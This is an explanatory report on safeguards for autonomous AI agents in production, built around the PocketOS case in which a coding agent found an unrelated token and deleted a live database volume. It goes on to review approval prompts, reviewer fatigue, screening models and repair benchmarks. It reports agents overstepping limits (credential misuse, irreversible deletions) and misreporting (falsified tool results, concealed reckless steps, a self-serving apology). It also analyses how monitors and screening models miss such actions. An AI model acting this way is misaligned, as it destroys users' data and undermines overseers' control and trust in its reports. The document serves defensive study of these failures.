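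They also disagree about backups. According to Railway's documentation, as quoted by Crane, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. The recovery probably relied on those copies, but a customer who couldn't see or restore from them couldn't include them in a recovery plan.

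### Which limits would have stopped the deletion

| Link in the chain | A limit that would have broken it |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to repair a credential mismatch itself | A fixed rule that stops the run after a login failure and asks a person |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | Running the agent where it can't read stored credentials |
| The token worked across the whole account | A token restricted to staging |
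| The agent sent the deletion request | Required approval for the command, or a block on connections to Railway |
| Railway accepted the request | Confirmation by a person through a separate channel |
| The deletion took effect at once | A delay during which the customer can cancel |
| The backups disappeared too | Backups in separate storage that the token can't reach |

The first limit would have caused little disruption, because a mismatched credential in a test system is rarely urgent. The second is harder to enforce than it looks. AWS's sample rules for Kiro stop the agent from reading files with names that usually indicate secrets, but they would miss a token someone had pasted into an ordinary script. Microsoft's and GitHub's designs are stronger because they keep real credentials out of the agent's environment.

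Cursor could have required approval for the request. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a copy of Cursor's documentation from June, users can choose a mode that runs only listed actions without approval, a mode that sends riskier commands to an automatic reviewer, or one called "Run Everything". Crane doesn't say which mode PocketOS used. An agent can confirm a deletion by typing "DELETE" or the name of a volume as easily as a person can, so Crane asked for confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner.

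PocketOS had written rules telling the agent not to take destructive steps, but the model sometimes ignored such boundaries. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 had reported similar behavior. When the model lacked a GitHub login, it found and used a token that it had recognized as someone else's. In another case, it found a Slack token and used it to post a message from its user's account. Anthropic also found Opus 4.6 more cautious than its predecessor in tests that included deleting data volumes. Greater caution on average did not protect PocketOS, because its token allowed one bad decision to destroy everything on the volume.

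### Delayed deletion

Railway already had the safeguard that would have helped most, but only for volumes deleted through its website. It waited 48 hours before erasing the data and emailed the customer a link to restore it. Requests sent by software skipped the delay. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) reported a loss of production data this way eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. The customer was trying to fix a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached in the same place, and deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

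After the PocketOS loss, Railway extended the delay to requests from software. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) explains that nobody, least of all an agent, should be able to destroy live data with a single command. Railway has also delayed the deletion of backups. In a help forum thread, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, Railway said it was also separating backups from volumes so that a deletion can't remove both.

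A delay works even when the model makes a bad decision, its token is too broad and a reviewer misses the mistake. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so with a 48-hour delay PocketOS could have restored the volume that afternoon.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Railway's window for a volume deleted at 17:00 on a Friday closes at 17:00 on Sunday, so a company closed for the weekend could miss it. A scheduled agent makes this more likely because it also runs at weekends. The warning email should go to a person, and the agent's token shouldn't be able to shorten the delay.

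Delayed deletion also covers only the operations that the hosting company recognises as deletions. An agent that logs in to the database and empties every table hasn't deleted a volume, so the data is lost immediately unless the customer has a backup. The delay doesn't suit every repair either. The online shop's agent plans to delete temporary files because the shop's disk will be full by 09:00. If the system holds those files on the same disk for 48 hours, the deletion frees no space and the shop still goes down. The agent would have to move the files to other storage first, which takes longer but keeps them recoverable.

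Railway's protections for its own agent may have gaps too. Abdelwahab wrote that this agent stages every destructive operation for the user to review. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reported asking the agent to analyse a connection error and then finding that it had deleted the database and its disk. This is one customer's report, and Railway didn't reply in the thread.

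### Whether "user error" rules out "AI error"

Amazon argued that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". That is true. ThinkReliability's *The $150 Million Human Error?* describes how, in 2017, somebody entered part of a command incorrectly during planned maintenance and removed too many servers, which disrupted AWS's S3 storage service for hours. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April didn't mention using an agent.

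According to the Financial Times, the Cost Explorer outage required both a role that allowed the agent to delete the environment and the agent's decision to delete it. Both the agent and the person who configured the role made mistakes, so "user error" and "AI error" can both be correct descriptions of the outage.

Some models make this kind of mistake much more often than others. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test of destructive actions in production 25.0% of the time, while the later Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time. If both models had the same permissions in the test, the difference came from the models. A company can therefore reduce its risk by choosing a model that fails less often, as well as by narrowing the agent's permissions.

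By AWS's own standards, an investigation also shouldn't stop at "user error". *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)*, AWS's guide to its review process, advises that a finding of "human error" may indicate missing checks, and that reviewers should always ask why the error was possible. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* lists identifying only human error, without adding training or automation to prevent it, as a common mistake. For Cost Explorer, a reviewer would then ask why Kiro had the engineer's full permissions and why one person could make the change alone. AWS's new safeguards suggest that its engineers did ask the second question, even though Amazon's public reply emphasised the user.

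A similar argument followed a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", but also said that its systems had let the error spread further than they should have. If Amazon's description is right, correcting the outdated page, the tool's inference, the engineer's reliance on it, or the systems that failed to contain the error might have prevented or reduced the outage.

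Amazon's "coincidence" argument has some merit. Engadget reports that the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week. At that level, the tools will be in use during many incidents even if they cause none. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it hasn't published the figures that would settle the question, such as harmful changes per thousand with and without an agent. Neither label determines who is legally responsible.

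### The agent's apology

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as a written confession, and a security executive quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* called the explanation revealing.

The reply has some value as a record of events, because an agent can reread the commands in its conversation. It is much weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other reply, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. This conversation contained the agent's rules, a disastrous deletion and a demand for an explanation. An apology that matches each rule to a breach fits that conversation whether or not it describes what led to the deletion.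 A different model that had deleted nothing would probably write a similar apology if it were given the same conversation.

In the passage Crane published, the agent doesn't mention searching for a token or using one meant for another purpose, though the deletion depended on that token. It cites a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, but the deletion wasn't a git command. It also implies that staging and production might have shared a volume. Neither Crane nor Railway has confirmed this, so the published accounts don't establish why a task in staging affected the production volume.

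Models can also misreport their own work. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes rare cases in which early versions of that later model took reckless steps and then seemed to hide them. Anthropic also examined the internal activity of another model, Mythos 5, and found signs that it was aware its destructive actions were transgressive as it took them. If Opus 4.6 was similarly aware during the PocketOS run, "I guessed" would be misleading as well as incomplete, but nobody has published such an analysis of that run.

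An investigator would learn more from the commands, their times and any reasoning the agent wrote before it acted. Engineers could then test an explanation by running the same task in a disposable copy of the system, 50 times with the mismatched credential and 50 times with a working one. If the agent deleted volumes only in the first set, the mismatch was probably the trigger. They could also repeat the test with the token removed to see whether the agent stopped or looked for another way to get access. Meanwhile, PocketOS would have to revoke the real token, because the agent could find it in the same file in a new session, despite any promise it had written in the last one.

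## How well human approval works as a limit

Most checks on a live service find nothing wrong, so an agent that rarely raises a false alarm can still send its reviewer mostly false alarms. Suppose a share p of checks meets a real fault. The agent catches a share s of those faults and raises a false alarm on a share f of the healthy checks. If it writes one proposal for each alarm, the share of proposals that are sound, in the sense of responding to a real fault, is:

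ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

A hypothetical company has an agent that checks 200 services every hour, or 4,800 checks a day, and two of those checks meet a real fault. If the agent catches 90% of faults, it catches 1.8 a day on average. If it raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the checks where nothing is wrong, it raises about 24 a day. The reviewer therefore receives about 26 proposals a day, of which about 7% are sound, and spends over two hours on them at five minutes each.

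Catching every fault would raise the share of sound proposals only to 7.7%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. With f at 0.05%, the reviewer gets about four proposals a day, about 43% of them sound, and reviewing them takes about 20 minutes. Checking more often lowers the share. With f back at 0.5%, a check every 15 minutes would produce about 96 false alarms a day for the same two faults, though an agent that remembered its earlier alarms could drop some repeats.

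These figures overstate how useful the agent's proposals are, because it can detect a real fault and still propose the wrong repair. They also leave out the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the reviewer approves every sound proposal and rejects 90% of the others. At the higher false alarm rate, the reviewer still approves more unnecessary changes than useful ones, 2.4 a day compared with 1.8. At the lower rate, the reviewer approves an unnecessary change about every four days. Experiments can test whether real reviewers reject close to 90% of unsound proposals.

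### What reviewers catch

Much of the data comes from coding agents because they ask for permission often. For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of the commands were safe, approving 97% of them could be exactly right.

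Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts. It used a research vendor to hire 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

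The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad approval did them no harm. An engineer responsible for a live database has more reason to read the prompt. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic makes auto mode, but it still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other studies used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly.

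But an agent's mistakes can mislead experts too. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as possible fraud. The trial randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. Bono altered some of the agent's verdicts so that each queue contained one threat marked as harmless and one harmless email marked as a threat. Analysts who saw the verdicts missed 46% of these threats, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. The two groups had similar error rates on the harmless emails (54% and 48%), and the difference could easily be chance.

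So the analysts kept checking the agent's alarms but were less careful when it found nothing. A scheduled agent's proposal is like an alarm, and its report that all is well is like a cleared email. Requiring approval for proposals gives nobody a reason to look for faults the agent missed. Although the analysts did not simply accept the alarms, both groups misjudged about half of the harmless emails.

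People are also poor judges of their own reviews. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with basic or better Python skills did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that passed the visible tests. The instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the fix. If a proper review of a production change took 11 minutes rather than five, reviewing the 26 daily proposals would take nearly five hours.

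Participants were more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These samples are small, but if the pattern holds for repairs, an engineer who has just rejected a bad proposal will review the next one carefully and may be less careful with the one after that.

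*Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, found that participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many approval screens likewise make rejecting a change more work than approving it, because approving takes one click while rejecting leaves the engineer with a fault to investigate.

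No experiment described here tested on-call engineers approving repairs to systems they run. The closest evidence comes from *ARGUS* (2026), a study of an agent that diagnoses faults in server clusters. The study covered only six engineers on one team. They checked each suggested command and then had to run it themselves, which demands more attention than pressing "Approve".

### What an approval request has to show

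*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt lacked information they needed, usually because it showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

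Reviewing an action is harder than reviewing code. A patch shows every line that will change, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. For example, a reviewer who sees only the command to restart a server can't tell how many customers are using that server.

A request to approve a production change therefore needs at least six pieces of information. The table shows them for the online shop, whose disk will be full by 09:00 because a clean-up job has stopped working.

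| The request must state | Example for the shop |
|---|---|
| The exact action | Delete the 4,212 temporary files on the attached list, all more than an hour old |
| The target | Production database server 3, which handles all orders |
| The evidence | Disk use rose from 70% to 80% since midnight, traffic is flat, and the clean-up job last succeeded at midnight. Not checked: whether a report is using the files |
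| The expected effect | Disk use falls to about 71% within five minutes, and orders continue normally |
| How to undo it | Deletion is permanent, so the agent first copies the files to separate storage for 48 hours |
| What happens if nobody answers | The agent deletes nothing. The request expires at 04:00, and the agent pages the on-call engineer at 06:00 |

When an approval request states the exact action and target, the system can limit the approval to the change on the screen. The engineer can then compare the result with the expected effect. If disk use falls only to 79% when a larger drop was expected, the diagnosis was probably incomplete.

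The request should list the missing check because Dissanayake's participants did badly when every visible test passed, and a request that shows only successful checks may produce the same false confidence. Current readings should also come directly from the monitoring system, because an engineer who reads only the agent's summary is partly judging how well the agent writes.

Products often don't tell reviewers how to undo a change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether people can recover from an action. This also helps reviewers decide how long to spend, such as a quick look at a restart that takes two minutes to reverse or the full 11 minutes on a permanent deletion.

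The system also has to treat a refusal as more than a failed command. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. That is useful when a coding agent can find a safer command. But if an engineer rejects the shop's deletion at 03:10 because a report needs the files, the agent shouldn't try a different command at 03:15 to delete them. The refusal should cover the files until a person lifts it, and later scheduled runs should be able to read it.

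### When nobody answers

Approval requests sent at night usually go unanswered, and products handle this differently. Claude Code's auto mode normally prompts the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, but if the run is unattended, it ends the run. AWS's operations agent pauses until an operator answers. Azure SRE Agent's Autonomous mode approves "ask" requests automatically. In GitHub's workflows, a pull request that no one reviews leaves the code unchanged.

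Ending the run prevents an unapproved change but, like pausing it, also stops the agent from looking for other faults. The approval request should therefore wait in a queue outside the run while new runs continue to read data.

A waiting request has two deadlines. The first is when it expires, which depends on how quickly the evidence becomes outdated. The shop's request expires at 04:00, and the agent needs fresh evidence to renew it. The second is when to wake somebody, which depends on when the harm begins. The disk fills at 09:00, so if an engineer needs an hour to wake up, investigate and fix the problem, and the company wants two hours to spare, the page should go out at 06:00. A single timeout can't serve both purposes, because using only the expiry time would wake an engineer at 04:00 for a problem that could wait, while using only the second deadline would let an engineer approve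 a deletion at 05:55 based on evidence from 03:00.

If the first engineer doesn't respond to a page asking for approval, the system can page a second. It should never treat silence as consent to a permanent change, since the agent can't tell whether an engineer agrees or is asleep. The company can instead approve a smaller, reversible action in advance. For example, an engineer could decide during the day that the agent may move temporary files to other storage if disk use passes 95% and nobody has answered two pages.

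### Approving every change or only the risky ones

People seem to pay less attention when they are asked to approve everything. Microsoft's planned guard therefore sends only riskier changes to a person, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening.

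That interpretation is plausible, although experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks that need more correction. It is also little help with an agent scheduled to run at 03:00, when nobody is there to watch or interrupt it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with them, monitoring them live and reviewing their work afterwards. A night run rules out live monitoring and usually joint planning, so the company has to rely more on limits set in advance, approval requests and later review.

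An experiment with a different kind of agent gives some support to requiring approval for every action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated personal assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model let routine actions through and asked about the rest, and participants blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote standing rules for categories such as spending and deletion and blocked about 20 percentage points less than the first group.

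The model in the second group sent all seven excessive actions to the participants for approval. These participants answered ten prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of eight, yet they approved slightly more of the excessive actions. Fewer prompts alone did not lead to better decisions. However, 18 prompts may be too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic's testers seemed to show after 50.

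The third group's result also shows a weakness of approval in advance. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The shop's advance approval is safer than a general rule about "deletion" because it names one action, one server and the conditions.

Whether engineers should review every production change or skip those a filter labels routine depends largely on how many changes there are. The invented company's better agent makes only four proposals a day, which one engineer can review properly. At that volume there is little reason to skip any, and reviewing them all avoids relying on a filter that may label a dangerous change as routine.

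Reviewing 26 proposals a day is a burden, but letting the agent act alone would be worse. Only 7% of its proposals respond to a real fault, so it would make about 24 unnecessary changes a day. The company should first reduce the false alarms, for instance by requiring a second measurement before the agent writes a proposal. Once one type of repair has a long record of being right and would affect little if it went wrong, the company can let the agent make that type without approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends an explicit rule for each kind of consequential action, such as deletions or permission changes, but allows the rules to differ.

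Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation erodes the skills that supervision requires. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and deliberately slowing down some decisions. A company could also measure its reviewers the way Anthropic measured its testers, by occasionally inserting a bad proposal that the system will never carry out. If reviewers reject only half of these, approval is a much weaker limit than the company assumed.

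### When a second model can screen proposals

A second model can remove weak proposals before a person sees them. Suppose one discards 90% of the invented company's false alarms and 5% of its sound proposals. The reviewer then sees about four proposals a day instead of 26, and about 42% of them are sound. This is nearly as good as cutting the agent's false alarm rate tenfold. But the second model will remove that many false alarms only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent.

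Anthropic's auto mode is the best documented example of a screen for actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screen detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to "clean up" a set of code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite a project's history. Scheduled agents make this error more likely, because they work from a general instruction that somebody may have written months earlier.

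The screen receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that they can't lead the screen to approve a command, and the tool results because they may contain planted instructions. In its tests, including both made the screen worse at catching excessive actions. Without them, this kind of screen can assess whether a command is dangerous or unauthorised, but not whether the diagnosis is right. To check whether the shop's disk is filling up, a screen would need the disk readings, and it should fetch them itself.

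A model shouldn't review its own work in the conversation that produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias* and found that they often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when it appeared in a fresh conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed planted instructions. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect by itself, so the remedy is to review the work in a new conversation. Companies also have to test a screening model on actions it produced itself, because the bias was much weaker with work from other sources.

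Even a separate model from another company may share the agent's mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.

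Suppose two models screen proposals, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss about 6% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the second model would catch about 40% of the first one's misses instead of 90%. Judging responses is a different task from judging repairs, so the correlation for repairs could be higher or lower.

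Choosing a very different model reduces the overlap in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models with the same developer or underlying design. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a smaller, openly available one was only 0.07. But the smaller models made many more mistakes, and on one of two datasets, a vote among the three leading models was slightly more accurate than a vote among a mixed group of 11.

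People and models can also overlook the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or 5%. They refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, so the ones it missed seem to be harder for people as well. Adding human review of every command would have raised the total blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, though an attentive engineer would presumably catch more.

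A screen may be more useful as a warning to the reviewer than as another vote. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT that was seriously wrong in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a coloured rating of each recommendation, averaged across three models from different families. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's, though the trial can't separate the effects of the rating and the accuracy figure. All the doctors had training in AI, but training alone may not be enough protection. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which flawed advice lowered the scores of doctors who had completed a 20-hour course.

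For a repair agent, such a warning could show the engineer that a second model found a different cause, along with the readings behind it. Neither model can correct a fault in the data they share. If the shop's disk sensor is stuck at 80%, both models will read 80%, and running a simple command to check the server's free space will be more useful than consulting a third model.

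## Research on automated repair: success rates, undo and enforced caps

In one demanding 2026 test, the best AI agents repaired about three quarters of the faults that researchers had planted in running systems. An agent that acts without approval needs safeguards for when it fails. Researchers have proposed undoing failed repairs, capping the number of changes, and checking conditions again just before each change. They have tried some of these safeguards on working systems but only described others.

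### How often agents find and fix faults

Researchers compare repair agents on benchmarks, which are sets of staged faults with known answers. Two such benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, appeared in 2025. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder set of 90 problems, 34 of them taken from those two. In each problem, a realistic application such as a hotel booking service runs on Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs across many machines and restarts them when they stop. The researchers then break something, for example by giving one service the wrong network port.

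The agent first submits an explanation of the cause. A language model compares this explanation with the right answer using nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent blamed a healthy component, and seven yeses earn a pass. This grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled explanations. The agent then reports that it has finished the repair, and ordinary software checks whether the fault is gone, the programs are healthy and users' requests succeed.

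Clark and colleagues ran every problem both on a quiet system and on one with brief, harmless disturbances in the background. The table gives the result for the quiet system first. STRATUS is a specialised repair agent, while Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are general coding agents.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
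| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do. The effect of the disturbances is still a concern for scheduled agents, which start without an alarm to guide them. All the agents tended to investigate the first plausible anomaly they found, and some dismissed evidence of the real cause because it didn't fit their explanation.

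Agents that misdiagnosed a fault still fixed it in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and conditions. Sometimes a standard remedy for the symptom worked, and sometimes the agent saw that the fault had persisted and tried something else. A successful repair therefore doesn't prove that the agent's explanation was right, and the underlying fault may return.

The agents did much worse on 13 problems of types missing from the older benchmarks. On a quiet system, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 28.2% of these, and Codex 15.4%. In one problem, a disk occasionally failed to read data. The agents blamed the application's error handling, and none suggested examining the disk. In another, an application gave up on each request after 50 milliseconds and retried it up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processing power then made every request time out and repeat, and the retries kept the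 system overloaded after the shortage ended. Agents usually found the bad retry setting but missed the capacity limit that made it dangerous.

High scores on the older benchmarks can also mislead. STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 83.3% of the 34 borrowed problems on a quiet system. But Clark and colleagues warn that in the original ITBench, an agent could "solve" eight of the 18 repair problems by restarting programs until the alert cleared, because a restart removed the planted fault, whereas a real configuration error would come straight back. AIOpsLab has a different weakness, in that it scores detecting, locating, explaining and repairing a fault as separate tasks and can reject a correct diagnosis because its wording doesn't match a fixed label.

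The newest scores cover only diagnosis. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) gives an agent saved records from 59 incidents and asks which components caused each one. The agent scores zero on an incident if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of the components it named that were true causes, so naming the only cause and one unrelated service earns 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% in May. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. A model that scores 56.2% may find every true cause in a larger share of incidents but lose points for naming extra components. The penalty makes sense for repair agents, since an agent with permission to restart servers might restart every one it suspects.

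None of these scores penalizes harm the agent does during a repair. In SREGym, an agent could take the booking service offline for ten minutes and still get full credit if the service was healthy at the end. A failed repair scores zero whether the agent changed nothing or broke three more services. ITBench-AA can't measure such harm because the agent works on saved records.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot study, looked for collateral damage when agents configured network equipment shared by several customers. Agents that ran into difficulty abandoned the task and left other customers' settings intact. The pilot had only four to 20 attempts per condition, far too few to show that damage is rare. A more useful finding is that the network kept customers' traffic separate whichever kind of interface the agent used, so the separation didn't depend on the agent's restraint.

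### Trying a repair and undoing it

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, designed their agent around a rule they call transactional no-regression: a repair attempt must never leave the system worse than it was before. To apply the rule, software needs a number for how bad things are. STRATUS uses a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

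If, for illustration, each alert counts as 1, each broken commitment as 5 and each unhealthy machine as 2, a system with three alerts, one broken commitment and two unhealthy machines has a severity of 3 + 5 + 4 = 12. A complete outage counts as infinite severity.

Each repair attempt then follows a fixed sequence:

1. **Lock.** STRATUS lets only one of its agents make changes at a time. The agents that detect and diagnose faults can only read.
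2. **Checkpoint.** It records the current state and severity.
3. **Try.** The repair agent runs at most 20 commands, with a dry run first where possible.
4. **Measure.** If the severity is the same or lower, the changes stay.
5. **Undo.** If the severity is higher, a separate undo agent reverses the recorded changes, starting with the latest. The repair agent can then try another plan.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves work off a faulty machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move but ends at 9, so the change stays. In another, the agent installs a bad version of a program. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

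The rule compares only the states before and after an attempt, so customers in the second example still experience the rise to 30. STRATUS can retry up to nine times, and each failed attempt could cause another temporary outage. The severity score also includes only what engineers chose to count, so deleting unpaid invoices could clear a disk alert and lower the score.

#### What the experiments found

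Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, using the older GPT-4o model. They also ran two weaker versions to see whether undo mattered.

| Version of STRATUS | Faults repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

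Retrying from a restored system gained seven successes, compared with one for retrying alone. The researchers attribute this to the damage each failed repair adds, which makes the next repair harder. The sample is small, but a difference of six problems is hard to dismiss. The best competing agent repaired six of the 13 problems.

STRATUS also repaired nine of ITBench's 18 problems (50%), against 9.2% for ITBench's own agent. According to the paper, eight of these repairs used the restart shortcut, so most of that result may not carry over to faults that survive a restart. The SREGym results are better evidence that the method still helps with newer models. Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for STRATUS's repair rate, the highest in their quiet tests, although several of them also worked on STRATUS.

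Repeated retries conflict with a common safety measure, the circuit breaker, which stops an agent after a set number of failed repairs. STRATUS retried at least five times in more than 30% of the AIOpsLab problems. A limit of two failed repairs would have ended those attempts early, including any that later succeeded. Unlike in a test system, each extra attempt on a live service may affect customers, so engineers could let an agent retry freely in a copy of the system and allow only one or two attempts in production.

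#### What undo cannot reach

STRATUS rejects any action it cannot undo. It can also replace a destructive action with a recoverable one, such as moving a file to a backup disk when the agent tries to delete it. Kubernetes makes many other changes easy to reverse, because engineers describe the arrangement they want and the software works to restore it. If an agent changes the number of running copies from six to four, STRATUS can set it back to six.

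Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is difficult for data inside applications and for effects outside the system. An agent can't unsend an email to customers, and if it restores an older copy of a database, orders that arrived during the failed repair may disappear. The rules that block destructive commands can also miss some, so the agent may still make an irreversible change.

STRATUS's undo could also overwrite other people's work. Its lock applies only to its own agents, so an engineer can still log in and change settings during the same incident. If the engineer corrects a setting after the checkpoint, the undo could restore the faulty value. A live service would need a lock that also covers people and other automation, or a check for outside changes before each undo.

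*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes preventing more of these problems. Its planning agent can request only seven types of action, each with a defined target and settings. A separate checker rejects requests that exceed their scope or conflict with other work, and reports which rule was broken. The agent has three attempts to write an acceptable plan. If none of the permitted actions deletes data, engineers don't need a way to undo deletion, but the agent also can't make useful repairs that the seven actions don't cover.

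*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* finds that evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. Operators of live services have published much less.

### Deployment data from a very large network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) reports results from live operation of a system at "a major cloud provider", which it does not name. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking group. One agent classifies the incident, a second plans a repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result and starts a rollback if the network's health declines. Before each repair, the system estimates which services would suffer if the repair failed, whether other devices could take over the load, and whether work elsewhere could add to the damage. If the estimated blast radius is too large, the system blocks the repair and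 calls an engineer.

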